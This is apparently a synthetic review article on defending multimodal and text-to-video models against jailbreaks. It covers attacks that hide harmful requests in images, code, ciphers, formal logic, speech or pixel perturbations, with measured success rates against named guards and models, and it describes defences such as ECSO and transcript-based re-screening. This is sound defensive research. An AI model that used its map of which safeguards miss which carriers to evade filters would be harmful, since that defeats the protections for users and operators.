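# Defending Multimodal and Text-to-Video Models Against Jailbreaks Carried by Images, Code and Sound

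## Jailbreaks, multimodal models and how safety is measured

A jailbreak is an input built to make an AI model produce content that its safeguards should refuse. Early jailbreaks were typed messages to chatbots. Many models now also take images, sound and video as input, and others generate video from a written description, so there are more ways to make a harmful request. A request's carrier is the form in which it reaches the model, such as typed text, words drawn inside a picture, code or speech. Safeguards designed for typed text often miss harmful requests in other carriers, and researchers disagree about where to fix this. Some convert every input into text and screen the text. Others train models and filters directly on images and video, correct the network's internal state while it runs, or check the output.

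Developers already combine several of these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that use safety-trained models with input and output filters, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested frontier models with widely accessible jailbreaks on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. It found that robustness varied substantially between providers and between the two subjects.

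### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injection

A safety-trained model will usually refuse an openly harmful request. A jailbreak changes the form of such a request to get the model to comply. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on language models, describes this change as a transformation T of a prompt P that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the response to T(P) fulfils the intent of P. Whoever scores the attack has to compare the response with the original request, because the transformed one may no longer look harmful. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also includes a filter in its definition, in which the attacker wants the most harmful output obtainable from an input whose visible toxicity stays under the filter's threshold.

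In a jailbreak the attacker is the user. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes it as a "direct prompting attack" for that reason, and lists indirect prompt injection separately, in which a third party plants an instruction in material that the system will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The recruiter, who is the user, never sees the text. A picture can carry either attack. The two differ in whether the person who submits the picture wants the harmful result, and the defences in the coming sections mostly assume that this person does.

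### How the two kinds of system work

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It has three parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, typically one for each small patch of the picture. Many systems use an encoder from the CLIP family, trained on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. An interface, often a small learned network called a projector, converts the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the vectors of the typed words as one sequence, and generates its answer a word or word fragment at a time. Audio-language models have the same design, with an encoder for sound. In some systems, as Liu and colleagues note, the interface is a second model that describes the image or recording in words, so the language model receives only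 text.

When a model uses a projector, the system never produces a written version of the image, so a filter that checks typed words cannot check it. The model encodes the input at a given layer as a vector of numbers, called the internal representation. Several of the defences discussed later measure or change that vector.

A text-to-video model generates a video from a written prompt, and most current ones do so by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to real videos and teach a network to predict the noise they added. To generate a video, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, until a clear video remains. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the video and expand it into full frames at the end. Unlike image generators, video generators also have parts that produce motion by relating each frame to its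 neighbours.

The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder turns its words into vectors, and cross-attention is the part of many video generators through which those words steer the picture. Each position in the unfinished video produces a query vector, and each word produces a key vector and a value vector. The network compares the query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the value vectors in those proportions:

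$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key vector. A position that is turning into a dog's ear takes most of its information from the word "dog". Some newer generators instead put words and video positions into a single sequence, which has much the same effect.

The harmful output of a vision-language model is text, while a text-to-video model can produce a harmful video without any sentence stating the harm. Video also allows temporally emergent risk, meaning harm that the prompt doesn't state but that appears as the generator continues the scene.

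### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers and operators can add safeguards at four points. An operator can screen the input with a guard, a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Anyone can download Llama Guard or WildGuard, and either will work in front of any model without retraining that model. Some systems also rewrite the input before it reaches the model. Developers can train the model itself to refuse, either with examples of good refusals or against known attacks. While the model runs, a detector can monitor its internal representations, or a correction can shift them. Finally, a guard can check the output, whether text or video frames.

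Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divide such measures into system-level defences, which leave the model unchanged, and model-level defences, which alter it. They describe filtering as the most widely used defence in production, but note that a jailbroken model can encode its answer in a form the output filter does not recognise. They therefore argue for defences inside the model as well.

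*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of four video generators with filters in different places, gives some idea of how much a filter's position matters. The percentages are the share of videos that GPT-4 scored as unsafe.

| Generator | Filter | Pornography | Political sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | on the prompt | 22.3% | 10.6% |
| Gen2 | on the video | 0.4% | 59.3% |
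| Stable Video Diffusion | on both | 0.1% | 70.2% |
| Open-Sora | none | 49.2% | 31.8% |

Filters on the finished video stopped nearly all the sexual content. Pika's prompt filter did better on political content, where, as Miao and colleagues explain, a sensitive keyword reveals the nature of the request. But Stable Video Diffusion filtered both prompts and videos and still had the worst political score of the four models, so what a filter screens for matters at least as much as whether it checks the prompt or the video. The comparison dates from 2024 and is loose, since the models also differ in training and capability.

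### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence in this field comes from a few shared test sets. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that pair a request with an image. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and pairs each question with three related images, making 5,040 pairs. FigStep rephrases a harmful request and places it inside an image as text (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). Defenders use it as a standard test for attacks of this kind. HADES, from 2024, pairs harmful written instructions with images that contain part of the harmful meaning.

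For video, T2VSafetyBench has 4,400 prompts covering 12 kinds of risk, including temporal risk, where each frame looks harmless but the sequence does not. *Two Frames Matter* (2026) describes SafeWatch as a video guard that has customisable policies, explains its decisions and was released with a large dataset of videos across several safety categories.

Only 845 of the T2VSafetyBench prompts come from jailbreak methods. Another 2,325 come from real users and 1,230 from GPT-4, so a score on the whole set mostly measures how a model handles ordinary harmful requests. MM-SafetyBench counts some answers as unsafe because AI models lack expertise in the subject. Given the questions as text alone, the smaller LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, failed on about 5% of the illegal-activity questions and 92% of the financial-advice ones. An average over all 13 scenarios therefore combines answers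 that help with harmful requests and answers on subjects where the model lacks expertise.

### Attack success and who judges it

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that yield harmful output, so defenders want it to be low. Most of the difficulty in measuring it is deciding whether each output is harmful.

Early papers judged whether an attack had worked by searching the model's answer for stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that with this method, the length at which the tester cut off the answer could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. Because nobody had standardised that length, they called comparisons between papers "effectively meaningless". Their benchmark, HarmBench, fixes it at 512 tokens (word fragments) and scores most behaviours with a trained classifier. They also proposed a test for vetting such classifiers, using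 answers that are easy to misjudge: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to some other request. Many previously used classifiers were not robust on this test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that the HarmBench classifier matches human judgement about as well as GPT-4 does.

Human judges remain the reference, but they are slow, and for video the work can be distressing. Miao and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers to watch whole videos, with at least three people rating each one. GPT-4 scored the same videos from one frame per second. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings exceeded 0.8 on eight of the 12 kinds of risk and was lowest, at 0.602, for disturbing content. In that category, the volunteers rated 97.8% of Pika's videos unsafe, while GPT-4 rated only 73.4% unsafe. The correlation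 for temporal risk was high, at 0.889, but should be treated with some caution because Pika's clips lasted three seconds, which gave GPT-4 about three frames each, and the other three generators produced very few videos in this category.

Those low counts had more to do with the models' limited abilities than with safeguards. By GPT-4's scoring, Pika had a temporal-risk rate of 81.3% and the others 10.1% or less. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to skill, since the weaker generators could not render the continuous changes that the category requires. A low ASR can mean that a model is safe or that it is not yet good enough to be dangerous, and these cases cannot be distinguished by ASR alone.

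Researchers now usually use another language model to judge text answers. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their model judge against human labels. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when perfect), was 0.68 on whether an answer was harmful and 0.79 on whether it was a refusal. A second model judge, scoring the same stored answers, was consistently more lenient, but the study's three defence set-ups came out in the same order for every guard. So it is probably safer to trust a ranking within one study than to compare percentages across studies. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object to single-number scoring and label each test case by the severity of the harm and by how well the text and the image each conceal it.

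### What a defence costs

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Any safety figure therefore needs to be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Testers usually measure over-refusal on harmless requests that look risky, such as those in the OR-Bench-Hard benchmark, so the measured rates are far higher than everyday users would see.

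Part of the over-refusal comes from the model rather than the defence. With no guard, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal rates of 25.8% on the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 59.8% on another, InternVL3-8B. When they put the guard LlamaGuard-3 in front of InternVL3, the rate was 59.3%. The guard added no over-refusal, but it would look terrible if that rate were reported without the baseline.

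Testers measure usefulness on harmless tasks separately, because a defence that blurs the image or shifts the model's internal representation can make answers worse even when it blocks no requests. For vision-language models, the common tests are MME and MMBench, which are multiple-choice, and MM-Vet, which has free-form answers graded with help from GPT-4. For video, testers check picture quality and whether the clip still matches its prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a set of 392 prompts, each with a starting frame, measures both prompt matching and safety, and finds a trade-off between video quality and safety.

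### When the attacker can choose

Most papers report an ASR for each attack, or the mean over several. A real attacker who fails with one method can try the next. Ensemble ASR is the share of harmful requests that at least one attack in a fixed set gets through. Zhang and colleagues, who borrow the idea from earlier work on image classifiers, write it as

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\,\max_{a \in A}\, s_a(b)$$

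where B is the set of requests, A is the set of attacks, and s is 1 if attack a succeeds on request b and 0 if it fails. The maximum is 1 as soon as any attack works. Take four requests and four attacks, each of which breaks a different request:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | broken | – | – | – | broken |
| Request 2 | – | broken | – | – | broken |
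| Request 3 | – | – | broken | – | broken |
| Request 4 | – | – | – | broken | broken |

Each of the four attacks has an ASR of 25%, so the mean is 25%, but the ensemble ASR is 100% because each attack breaks a different request. If all four had broken the same request, both the mean and the ensemble ASR would be 25%. The mean doesn't measure this overlap, which determines how exposed the system is.

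Real attacks overlap rather little in which behaviours they succeed on. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 100 HarmBench behaviours. Against the best single guard, the mean ASR was 17 to 20%, while the ensemble ASR was about four times as high, at 66% on Qwen2.5-VL and 82% on InternVL3. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. A stronger setting of SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote, lowered the mean ASR from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the ensemble ASR from 81% to 83%. These shifts are small compared with the study's margin of error of eight to ten points, so they do little more than illustrate the possibility.

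Ensemble ASR is limited by the set of attacks tested. Adding an attack can raise the figure but never lower it, so two ensemble results are comparable only when they use the same attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, can also use an attack outside the set.

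## Why a request in an image, in code or in sound gets past text safeguards

Many guards accept only typed text. If a user puts a harmful request in a picture, these guards receive only the words typed beside it, which may be harmless. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by sending 100 harmful requests to three guards, once as typed text and once as plain, legible text in an image.

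| Guard | What it accepts | Blocked as typed text | Blocked as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | text | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text and images | 99 | 99 |

The two text guards also let through all 200 harmless requests that the study sent as images. They have no image input, and the test software removed the picture before calling them, so their scores of zero don't measure how well they judge pictures.

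Even when a request gets past the guard, the model may refuse it. Without a guard, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 6% of the image requests, while Pixtral-12B gave them to 60%. Adding either text guard to Pixtral-12B left that figure almost unchanged, at 59% and 61%. The guard that accepts images cut it to 2%.

The model's own safety training can have a milder form of the same weakness. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note that this training is usually strongest for text, although the same language model writes the answer whatever form the request takes. The benchmark *UniSAFE* (2026) tests for one likely consequence, that a model may check words in an image less strictly than words a user types.

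### What each safeguard misses

When a request carried by an image, code or sound still contains a readable message, a defender can convert it to plain text and screen that text. Otherwise, the defence has to work on the image or sound itself, on the model's internal representation, or on the output.

| Carrier | Safeguard that misses it | Is there a message to read back? |
|---|---|---|
| Text drawn in an image | guards that accept only text | yes, word for word |
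| Request dispersed over an image | guards that accept only text, and guards that see one piece at a time | yes, in pieces |
| Picture that supplies the missing meaning | guards that judge text and image separately | in part, as a description |
| Small pixel or waveform changes | all guards that rely on words, including transcripts | no |
| Code | text guards that work best on plain language | yes, but hard to restate |
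| Pictured code | text guards, often even after transcription | yes, as code |
| Speech | guards that accept only typed text | yes, the spoken words |

### Text in an image, whole or in pieces

Text drawn in an image is the easiest of these to recover, because a transcription returns the whole request. Some models also resist it without an added defence. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that FigStep, the standard attack of this kind, succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On three open-weight models, the rate was 13% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% for Gemma-3-4B and 73% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. An operator who runs an open model therefore has more reason to worry about text in images.

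A request dispersed over an image is harder to recover, because its parts appear in different places among unrelated content. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues found that the transcript contained a median of 75% of the original request's content words, but a model often failed to put them together when asked to restate the transcript as one plain request.

### Pictures that supply the missing meaning

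Sometimes the text and the image are each harmless alone but harmful together. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists four kinds of input that can lead to a harmful answer: both parts unsafe, only the text unsafe, only the image unsafe, and neither unsafe. The SIUO benchmark tests the last kind. Separate text and image guards could each classify their half of such an input correctly and still let it through.

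A guard that accepts images may still classify them poorly. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard of that name, tested several others on images with all text removed. It scored them by F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when the classifier misses harmful images or flags harmless ones. The vision version of LlamaGuard-3 scored 0.0025 at recognising weapons and 0.19 at recognising violence, though it was built for conversations about images and the test fell outside that use. Hateful memes were the hardest category overall, with no guard scoring above 0.87, because a meme's meaning depends on its words, its picture and some knowledge of the group it targets.

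How much of this meaning can a written description preserve? Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, distinguish images that are a wrapper for a harmful request from images that are the basis of the harm. A wrapper hides a request that would be complete without the picture. In the other case, a user might send a technical drawing with a question that would be innocent about most drawings. Their definition has three conditions:

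- A text-only model cannot achieve the harmful goal from the words alone, however the user rephrases them.
- A capable vision-language model can achieve it with the image.
- A text-only model still cannot achieve it when it also receives a description of the image up to 512 tokens long.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues conclude that screening a caption cannot stop such requests, because the caption loses the structural detail the harm depends on. The definition does not quite support this, because it concerns the detail needed to carry out the task, and screening only requires enough detail to identify the task as harmful. A caption that identifies a drawing as a weapon diagram might be enough, even if nobody could build anything from it. Models given the image often recognise the harm. In the study's tests of direct requests, with no further attempt at persuasion, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to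 0.6% and InternVL3-8B to 27.2%.

### Changes with no readable message

An attacker can also make changes to an image or recording that are too small for a person to notice. Jain and colleagues write the altered input as the original plus a perturbation δ, with a limit on its size:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the list of pixel or sound values, the double bars measure the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The choice of p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, ε limits the change to each value, so every pixel may change slightly, while with p = 0 it limits how many values can change. The attacker looks for a change within this limit that makes a harmful answer more likely.

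Such changes work because an encoder can convert two nearly identical pictures into quite different vectors. Developers often reuse encoders trained for other purposes and inherit their weaknesses. A transcription of the altered picture contains only what the original showed, so a guard that reads the transcription cannot detect the attack. Zhang and colleagues excluded these attacks from *Blind, Not Weak* for that reason, so their results on recovering text do not cover them.

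The most effective changes usually require access to the model's weights. This gives closed models some protection, but a change designed on one model can transfer to another, particularly if the two share an encoder. The evidence on images is much more extensive than the evidence on sound. Of the 65 studies of all kinds of attacks that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

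### Code and the decode gap

Code is a different problem because a text guard receives the whole request and still often fails to block it. The decode gap is the difference between what a guard blocks in plain language and what it blocks when the same request is encoded in program code, a cipher, formal logic or a language that was rare in the guard's training data.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues tested guards on the same harmful requests in plain text and in a code wrapper. The guards blocked 97.4% of the plain-text requests and 43.4% of the wrapped ones, a gap of 54 points. The drop was statistically significant for four of the five guards. The fifth, LlamaGuard-3, blocked 94% in both forms.

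LlamaGuard-3 has no decode gap by this measure, but much of its apparent success seems to come from flagging the wrapper itself rather than the harmful request inside it. In the same wrapper, it blocked 61% of harmless requests, up from 10%, and the difference between its block rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 84 points to 33. This would be a problem for a service whose users are programmers.

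The gap appears with more than one kind of encoding. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard on requests encoded as code and as formal logic. It blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 when given the encoded versions an attacker would send, and 98 when given the original requests. A real defender wouldn't have the originals, so the 98 only shows how many requests WildGuard could block if they were decoded perfectly.

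Guards can do even worse with ciphers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that neither LlamaGuard-3 nor WildGuard blocked more than two in 100 harmful requests in any of the ciphers they tested. The guards may never have extracted the harmful content, or they may have extracted it and still returned a verdict of "safe". More training on verdicts could help only in the second case, and the method used could not establish which explanation was right for ciphers. The researchers also found little evidence, in the conditions they tested, that guards react only to how an encoding looks, though LlamaGuard-3's behaviour with code suggests that this may not hold for every encoding.

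A defender can also fail to read a message that is fully present. *Blind, Not Weak* checked 120 requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A simple program recovered every request exactly, while the vision-language models used as decoders recovered none. The models also restated only 3 to 4% of the requests in code. For a standard encoding, an ordinary program may therefore be a better decoder than a language model. A prose summary of code can also leave out the details that made the program harmful.

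Attackers can also combine carriers. In *PiCo*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) put requests in pictures of code and reported success rates of 84.13% on Gemini Pro Vision and 52.66% on GPT-4, though both models have long been superseded. A text guard alone cannot read such a picture, and transcribing it gives the guard code instead of a plain-language request, so the decode gap remains.

### Speech

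A defender can also transcribe a spoken request, but a text guard has no transcript to check unless the operator adds that step.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) divides the attacks into three classes. Semantic attacks change the wording before it becomes speech, acoustic attacks change how the voice sounds, and signal attacks alter the recording itself. A transcript preserves the wording, so a guard can check it as it would typed text. The transcript discards accent, emotion and background noise, which can affect whether the model complies. Losing them may help the defender if the transcript is accurate. Jain and colleagues describe attacks in which unusual pronunciation evades the safeguards while the model still understands the request, so a transcriber that recognizes speech less accurately than the model would create another vulnerability.

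### Which property of an image matters

Attack images differ in many ways at once, so defenders cannot tell from success rates alone which difference matters. The answer affects which filter they need, because detecting clutter in images takes much less compute than interpreting their content. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes using 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and images based on four published families of attack. They tested five vision-language models, two of them commercial.

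In each controlled comparison they kept the harmful instruction identical and changed only the image. They considered four properties:

- how many separate regions the image has
- how much fine detail it contains, measured by the variation in its pixels and the size of the compressed file
- whether its parts are photographs or generated pictures
- how closely its content relates to the request

Before querying any model, they measured which properties differed between the two sets of images. They attributed a result to a property only if no other measured property differed.

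GPT-4o's refusals weakened because of what the attached picture contained, not simply because there was one. The model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests when they were sent as text alone, to none when an unrelated, harmless picture accompanied them, and to 28.4% when they came with one type of attack image.

Only one result met the rule for attributing an effect to a single property. Some of the images included generated scenes related to the request. Chen and colleagues reassigned these scenes among the requests, which removed each scene's specific connection to its request but kept the amount of detail, the number of regions and the source of the pictures the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 11.9 percentage points. It fell by 8.9 points in a further check within categories of harm, though this check used many of the same images. None of the other four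 models showed a significant effect.

This is a fairly small effect on one model. The study's success rates varied by about ten points depending on which model judged them, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The study also doesn't show why relatedness helped. The related scenes may have made the request more persuasive, or the unrelated ones, which still showed harmful subjects, may have made the model more cautious.

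The number of distinct regions had no detectable effect on the two models tested. An earlier version of that test appeared to show a 46-point rise on Gemma-3-4B, but the comparison was invalid because the request's text was not visible in the simplest images. A difference in padding and borders, which was not among the four properties, was associated with a 19-point gap on the same model. These results are a reason to distrust explanations based on comparing whole attacks.

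Neither pixel variation nor file size reliably separated the pieces of one type of attack image from ordinary photographs, so a filter based on either would miss attacks or block harmless pictures. A picture's connection to the question is no better as a warning sign, since people also send related pictures with innocent questions.

### Why video is different

In most of these cases the attacker's input contains a harmful request in a form the safeguard fails to recognise, but a prompt for a text-to-video model may contain no such request. A sentence or two leaves most of a video's content unspecified, and the model fills in what happens between the events the prompt mentions. The harm may then exist only in the finished video, as with temporally emergent risk.

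Many video generators also accept a reference image, often as the opening frame. *SafeGen-Bench* describes a frame of hands next to a knife, which can become a cooking video or a scene of self-harm depending on the prompt. An image guard that sees only the frame can't distinguish the two, so blocking the frame would also block the cooking video. The benchmark's text guard did better than its image guard on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt often states the harm, but it loses that advantage when both the prompt and the frame look innocent.

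The reference image can also contain instructions without words. Users add arrows, sketches and boxes to a picture to show the generator what should move and where. *VPA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a defence for image-to-video models, warns that such marks can look harmless in a still image but still convey a harmful intention. A transcription would omit an arrow, and a caption might mention it without describing what the movement would lead to.

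A guard may interpret an innocent-looking prompt correctly and still miss harm that the generator adds. To catch that harm, it would have to predict what the generator will add or wait and check the frames. Prediction leads to over-refusal because ordinary users send the same kinds of prompts and marks, and *VPA-Guard* acknowledges that an imperfect defence could block their legitimate edits. Checking the frames avoids the guesswork, but only after the operator has paid to generate the video.

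## The case for turning everything into text before screening it

Developers have done most of their safety work on plain-language text. The language model inside a vision-language model has usually learned to refuse harmful typed requests before anyone connects it to an image encoder. Supporters of text conversion argue that a defender should build on this by recovering the message from the image or code, writing it out in ordinary words, and checking it with the existing safeguards. The operator doesn't have to retrain anything or have access to the model's weights, and can switch to a better text guard when one appears.

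The main alternative is to train the vision-language model itself to refuse. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* that this training needs harmful requests that fool the model, which are laborious to write for text and even harder to create for images.

### Answering without the image

Gou and colleagues developed their own defence, ECSO, after testing five vision-language models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture attached, while all five did so almost every time without it. The image had suppressed the models' refusal training. Gou and colleagues suspect that adding image vectors makes the input less like those on which the language model learned to refuse.

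The models were also good at recognising harmful answers. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from the open model LLaVA-1.5, half of them harmful, and had the five models label each one. LLaVA-1.5 and one other model were right more than 95% of the time, and giving them the image as well made little difference.

ECSO uses both findings:

1. The model answers the question and picture as usual.
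2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model describes the picture. It has the user's question while doing so, to make it more likely that the description includes the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the question and the description, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

If F is the model, v the picture, x the question and each P a fixed instruction, the four calls are

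$$\tilde{y}=F(v,x),\quad s=F(v,P_{\text{det}}(x,\tilde{y})),\quad c=F(v,P_{\text{trans}}(x)),\quad y=F(\varnothing,P_{\text{gen}}(c,x))$$

where ỹ is the first answer, s the safety verdict, c the description and y the final answer. Only the last call omits the picture.

Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on eight of the 13 MM-SafetyBench scenarios, leaving out those on which text-only models already did badly. When the image contained the harmful phrase as text, the share of harmless answers rose from 48.1% to 90.3%. When it combined the phrase with a generated picture, the share rose from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The starting figures here are averages of the paper's eight scenario scores. The paper prints lower averages, about 32%, which match neither those scores nor the gains it reports.)

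Removing the picture explains only part of ECSO's gain. With ECSO, the model did better than it had on the same requests as plain text, where 81.9% of its answers were harmless. Gou and colleagues attribute that to the instruction in the last step. When they left the picture in for that step, alongside the description, 85.6% of answers on VLSafe were harmless, against 91.8% without it. Removing the picture therefore accounts for only about six points of ECSO's 71-point gain on that set. Leaving it in reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image, the main case the method is meant for.

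ECSO has little effect on answers to ordinary questions. On three standard tests of usefulness, the five models wrongly flagged between 0 and 4.6% of their own answers. After a false alarm, the model still answers from the description of the image instead of automatically refusing. But the description has to fit the question. In one example, a model working from a general caption gave a wrong answer about the positions of two elephants, then answered correctly when it wrote the caption with that question in mind.

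ECSO can also produce training data. Gou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaVA-1.5 on ECSO's answers and another on human-checked answers to the same requests, and the copy trained on ECSO's answers was safer. They acknowledge that ECSO depends heavily on the language model's ability to recognise and refuse a harmful request. Any gap in the model's text safety remains after the conversion.

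### Why a blank picture can make ECSO work

ECSO converts images to text but does not decode typed requests written in code or formal logic. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, found that attaching an unrelated "decoy" image to each of these encoded requests led ECSO to start blocking many of them.

They tested five commercial models, all since superseded, on 100 HarmBench requests in each of two encodings. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) under ECSO before and after they added the decoy, and the share of harmless requests the model refused.

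| Model | ASR, code | ASR, formal logic | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% → 32% | 67% → 27% | 21% → 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% → 21% | 55% → 26% | 9% → 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% → 10% | 59% → 13% | 11% → 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% → 4% | 62% → 4% | 4% → 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% → 0% | 56% → 41% | 3% → 63% |

Claude's figures for code say little about ECSO, because the provider's own filter had already stopped most of those requests.

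A blank white decoy image worked about as well as a photograph, and without ECSO the decoy had little effect on ASR. This seems to be because ECSO, in this set-up, ran its self-check only when the input included an image, so adding any picture to a typed request switched the defence on. An operator could presumably get the same benefit by running the self-check on typed requests too. The effect also appeared on three open models run without any provider's filter, though its size varied a lot. For code, the ASR fell by 45 points on InternVL3-8B and by 13 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

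These reductions are probably overstated. In the study's worked example, the self-check and the final step received the original request in plain words, whereas a real defender would have only the encoded version. *Blind, Not Weak*, which shares several authors with the decoy study, found the same advantage in its own test of ECSO and removed it.

The decoy also made models refuse many more harmless requests, and most of that increase occurred even without ECSO. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried attaching the decoy only when a small detector model classified a request as encoded. The detector recognised nearly all the code and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this kept the ASR for code at 10% while refusals of harmless requests returned to 11%. But the detector recognised only 12 to 16% of the requests in formal logic, so the ASR for those fell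 only from 49% to 42%.

### Recover, decode and re-screen

The pipeline in *Blind, Not Weak* applies the same idea before the model answers, and it handles encoded text as well as images. It takes a request with typed text t and an image v, either of which may be missing:

1. **Recover.** The target model transcribes all the text in the image and adds one sentence about anything else it shows. The pipeline joins this transcript to the typed text, and the result is r.
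2. **Decode.** The target model restates r as a plain request, d, in one or two sentences. Its instructions forbid it to answer the request.
3. **Screen.** An ordinary guard checks d. If it flags d as harmful, the user gets a fixed refusal.
4. **Re-screen.** This step is optional. The same guard also checks r, the version from before decoding, and a flag on either version blocks the request.
5. **Answer.** If the request passes, the target model answers the original input, including the original image.

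If a request is hidden in a picture, r contains the transcript, but if the user types a request in code, r is just the code they sent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with two target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and five guards. WildGuard, LlamaGuard-3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images. The researchers applied each of 11 attacks (five text encodings and six ways of putting a request in an image) to the same 100 harmful behaviours. To measure over-refusal, they drew 300 requests from OR-Bench-Hard, 30 from each of its ten categories, and sent each one both as text and as an image. The benchmark's file is sorted by category, so an earlier sample of its first 100 requests had covered only two of the ten.

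A blocked request always gets the same refusal message, so the researchers could count the guard's decisions directly instead of inferring them from whether the target model later gave a harmful answer.

### What a transcript adds, and what it costs

When the harmful request was only in the image, giving the text guards a transcript raised their block rate from 0% to between 67% and 90%. The next table shows how many percentage points each guard's block rate rose when it received the raw transcript, averaged over all six image attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, including one that leaves a revealing phrase in the typed text.

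| Guard | Rise for harmful requests | Rise for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 17 | 28 |

GuardReasoner-VL gained much less because it already received the image as input. This is good evidence that the text guards' main problem was missing input. If the transcript had made every guard stricter, GuardReasoner-VL should have gained about as much as the others.

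The increase in harmless requests blocked varied far more between guards than the benefit did. LlamaGuard-3 blocked nine percentage points more of the harmless requests and WildGuard 69 points more, although both received transcripts of the same images. A text guard given a transcript can make the same mistakes on pictures that it already makes on typed text.

Decoding turned out to be less useful than its place in the pipeline suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the input to WildGuard, again on the image attacks:

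| What WildGuard received | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text only | 9% | 0% |
| Raw transcript | 92% | 69% |
| Transcript reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| Decoded request | 69% | 48% |

The raw transcript was the best input for catching attacks. It kept about 80% of the original request's content words, while the decoded version kept about 40%. But decoding helped harmless users, because a plain restatement tends to soften wording that the guard would have flagged. It also helped catch attacks typed in set theory or formal logic, which WildGuard blocked much more often after the model restated them.

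### The trade-off, stage by stage

A high block rate on image attacks doesn't necessarily protect the system, because an attacker can switch to code. Ensemble ASR, taken over all 11 attacks, accounts for this. For WildGuard on Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were:

| Stage | Ensemble ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| With recovery and decoding | 68% | 62.3% |
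| With re-screening as well | 43% | 83.3% |

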